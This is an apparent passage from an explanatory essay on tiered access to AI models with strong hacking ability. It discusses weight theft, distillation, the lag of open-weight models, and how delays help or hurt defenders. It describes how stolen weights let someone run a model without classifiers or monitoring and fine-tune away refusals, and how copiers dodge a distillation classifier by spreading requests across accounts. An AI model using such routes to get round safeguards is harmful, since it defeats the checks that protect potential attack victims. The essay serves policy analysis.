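All of these controls are part of the service people use to access the model. Someone who stole the shared weights of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 could run the model without classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and could fine-tune away its refusals. Leaving exploit material out of the training data would make a stolen model less useful for attacks, but it would also make the model less useful to defenders.

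The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into data centres, and defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority. RAND judged that reaching that level would take years of further investment.

A company with a good tiering scheme and weak internal security would keep out ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, which could steal the model itself. The thief would still have the model even if the company cancelled every account. OpenAI has raised security standards for the places where it trains and tests its models, which it says came at great cost and delayed its research. There is no public measure of how well any of the leading companies would withstand a serious attempt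 at theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many requests, collects the answers and uses them to train another model. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. Fable has a classifier for such attempts, and Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, so the copier collects answers from a less capable model.

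Access tiers give some direct protection against copying, because Fable's answers should contain few exploits for another model to learn from. They may not protect against someone who collects only its answers to ordinary programming tasks. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its coding and reasoning skills, a model that learned those skills from Fable's harmless answers could also become better at attacks. Its owner could then release it without safeguards.

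Distillation is hard to detect because ordinary customers, such as a company that uses Fable to write software all day, also send thousands of requests. The classifier therefore has to identify distillation by the pattern or purpose of the requests. A careful copier can also spread the requests over many accounts.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most serious limit on tiered access because anyone can use them without theft or deception. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

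If that gap stays the same, it also limits how long a restriction can work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so an open-weight model would match it between August and November. After that, refusing access to Mythos Preview would mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules. A company would have to apply its strictest limits to newer models and relax them on older ones. OpenAI's tiers roughly follow this pattern, with fewer refusals for Blue users on older models than on GPT-6.2 Astra.

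The gap is an average over test tasks, so it may be longer for the hardest attacks. A large open-weight model also needs expensive hardware, which a small-time thief may not have but could rent. Meanwhile, the closed models continue to improve, so defenders may stay several months ahead indefinitely, but only if the companies give them access to the newest one.

### What defenders gain and lose from a delay

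The main argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. A few organisations can protect many people this way. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safe from it. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and OpenAI supplied proposed patches with its reports.

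Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1. Defenders apparently start to run out of bugs that one model can find, but the next model then uncovers more. Each more capable model therefore requires its own delay before wider release.

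A delay also helps only people who install the patches. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in April, the maintainers release a fix in May, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw in September. A shop that updates in June benefits from the delay. A factory that updates its machines only in December is as exposed as it would have been without the delay, and perhaps more, since attackers can study the patch.

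Restricting access harms defenders outside the trusted tiers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, TechCrunch reported that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Organisations outside the United States had to wait longer for Mythos 5.1. A security firm founded six months ago may have excellent staff but lack the documents required for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Its established competitors would then get a better tool and find more bugs, which would make their next application easier.

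Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. The companies also have money at stake. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A company in that position could be tempted to favour large customers, or to describe its models as more dangerous than they are. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, but applicants can't check how it chooses. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

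The companies can make the restrictions less of a burden by giving people the results of a restricted model without open-ended use of it. Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches, now runs on Mythos 5.2 and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers, including those that have not passed the security vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Claude Security may work well for customers who only want to patch software, but it does not meet the needs of researchers who must build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

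The hobbyist loses very little, because the default version of Fable will still find and fix the flaw in login.py. Strict limits most affect independent researchers and new firms whose work involves attacking systems with permission. The case for limiting them is strongest in the first months after a model's release, when attackers have nothing comparable and large projects such as Firefox are still patching. It becomes much weaker once open-weight models are as capable, because the limits then keep verified researchers from using abilities that any attacker can get by downloading a model.
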